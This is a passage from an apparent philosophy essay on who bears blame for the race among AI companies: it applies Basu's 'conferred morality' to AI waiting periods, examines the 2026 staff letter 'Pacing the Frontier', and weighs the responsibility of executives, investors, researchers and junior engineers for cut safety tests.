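Basu concludes that some of the bad things people do together are nobody's fault, and that we should regard them as we regard earthquakes. He says the same of cases where many people each do too little damage to a shared resource to matter, and here he disagrees with Braham and van Hees. But he thinks a law can make such conduct wrong, and he calls this *conferred morality*. He imagines 100 villagers who throw their rubbish into two identical ponds. The fish in a pond die if more than one person uses it, so no villager can save any fish alone. If a law closes one pond and people obey it, the fish there survive, and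 it becomes wrong to throw rubbish into that pond, even though lawmakers chose the pond arbitrarily.

A compulsory waiting period for AI models could work in the same way. There may be nothing special about 60 days, but once people at every company are waiting 60 days, anyone who secretly waits only 30 is cheating.

Basu's players can only choose A, B or C, so the comparison with earthquakes is a much better excuse for them than for real leaders. Basu himself points out that a real person could propose that both choose A. The heads of the AI companies answered Amodei's essay within hours, so they can make proposals to one another.

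### The staff letter

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement warning that AI might soon improve too quickly for people to understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

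Nobody who signed can later claim not to have known about the race or its dangers. But the signatories didn't promise to do anything themselves, and they didn't ask for a pause, as The Decoder observes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Signing was probably quite safe for many of them. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Altman said that OpenAI had helped to word the letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July did so anonymously, by akrolsmir's count in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their signatures add to the total but don't help colleagues find one another.

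John Schulman, now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government. The staff could have gone further by making a conditional promise of their own, for example to stop using AI models to build more capable ones if half of their colleagues at each of the main companies agreed to do the same. Nobody would have had to stop alone, and managers would have learned how many of the staff were serious.

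### From chief executives to junior staff

Chief executives have the most to answer for, because they can make, accept or refuse an offer to slow down. It is hard to blame an executive for not stopping alone for a year if her company would collapse. But we can blame her if she never made a definite offer, such as "we will run every planned test before release if these two companies do the same, and here is how you can check". If she has made such an offer, supported a law that would bind her own company and kept its testing as complete as she could, she has probably done enough. An executive who wants to race, but calls for restraint in public and rejects it in private, is to blame both for rejecting it and for misleading people about why the race continues.

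The example laboratory's chief executive made no offer to her rivals. She also can't use the race to excuse the laboratory's missing tests, unless waiting for those tests would have threatened the laboratory's survival. The four committee members who voted yes share some responsibility for the rivals' cuts if they should have expected those cuts, but less than the rivals' own managers do.

Investors differ in how much influence they have. A fund manager with a seat on the board can ask what the company's executives would do if their rivals agreed to wait, and is to blame if she demands an early release while knowing that tests are missing. Someone with a pension has almost no influence and may not know which AI companies she owns shares in. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so blaming everyone who profits from the race would mean blaming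 much of the public.

Executives sometimes say that investors would punish a delay. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day its six-week delay was announced, less than two weeks after they were listed on the stock exchange. The rise proves little, because a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major index on the same day. But executives who use this excuse should now be able to point to some investors who objected.

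Senior researchers usually can't commit a company to a pause, but they understand the dangers, know their counterparts elsewhere and are hard to replace. We can reasonably expect them to ask their chief executive to make rivals a definite offer, and to help work out how rivals could check each other's testing. A researcher who has tried this and failed isn't to blame for the race merely because he still works at the company. Someone who privately thinks the race is reckless, but leads work that speeds it up and raises no objection inside the company, is to blame for doing so, even if he signed a letter.

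A junior engineer is rarely to blame for acceleration. He has little influence even on his own company, another engineer might do his work if he refused, and he knows less about the rivals than his managers do. He may be to blame if he ignores an easy chance to help, such as signing a promise that would take effect only if hundreds of others signed. On Young's model he also has a modest duty to support better rules, but having that duty does not make him to blame for the race.

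### Where blame runs out

Sometimes a company's leaders don't know what their rivals are doing. Suppose the laboratory's leaders had good reason to believe that both rivals were cutting their tests, the rivals' leaders had good reason to believe the same about the laboratory, and all of them were wrong. They might then all cut tests in response to cuts that nobody had made. If none of them could have found out the truth, nobody is to blame for the misunderstanding. But the leaders of each company could at least have published its testing schedule, and a leader who kept hers secret to worry her rivals can't complain that they guessed wrong.

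Companies may also have no agreement to join. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies may avoid working together on safety because their cooperation might count as a cartel under American competition law. Amodei asked for an exemption from these rules, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The legal risk is a fair excuse for not signing a private deal with a competitor, but not for cutting a company's own tests or opposing a law that would slow everyone down. Altman himself said that companies needn't wait for an exemption to start improving safety.

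If a rival company's leaders refuse every reasonable offer, or officials in their country won't let them accept, we can't blame the leaders of the other companies for the lack of an agreement, but they still have to decide how fast to go. A careful leader might then reasonably keep competing if she has good evidence that withdrawing would leave the field to more reckless people. She would need to keep checking that evidence, since it supports a choice that also benefits her own company.

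The laboratory's effect on the pace may also be impossible to trace. Suppose the two rivals cut their testing from ten weeks to six after the laboratory's release. One may have decided to do so a month before the release, independently of the laboratory. The other may have been reacting to the laboratory, to cheaper computer chips, to a new competitor abroad or to all three. If its managers don't know which of these made the difference, outsiders are unlikely to find out. We can still blame the laboratory's committee for risking further cuts, but we can't say how many of the lost weeks it caused.
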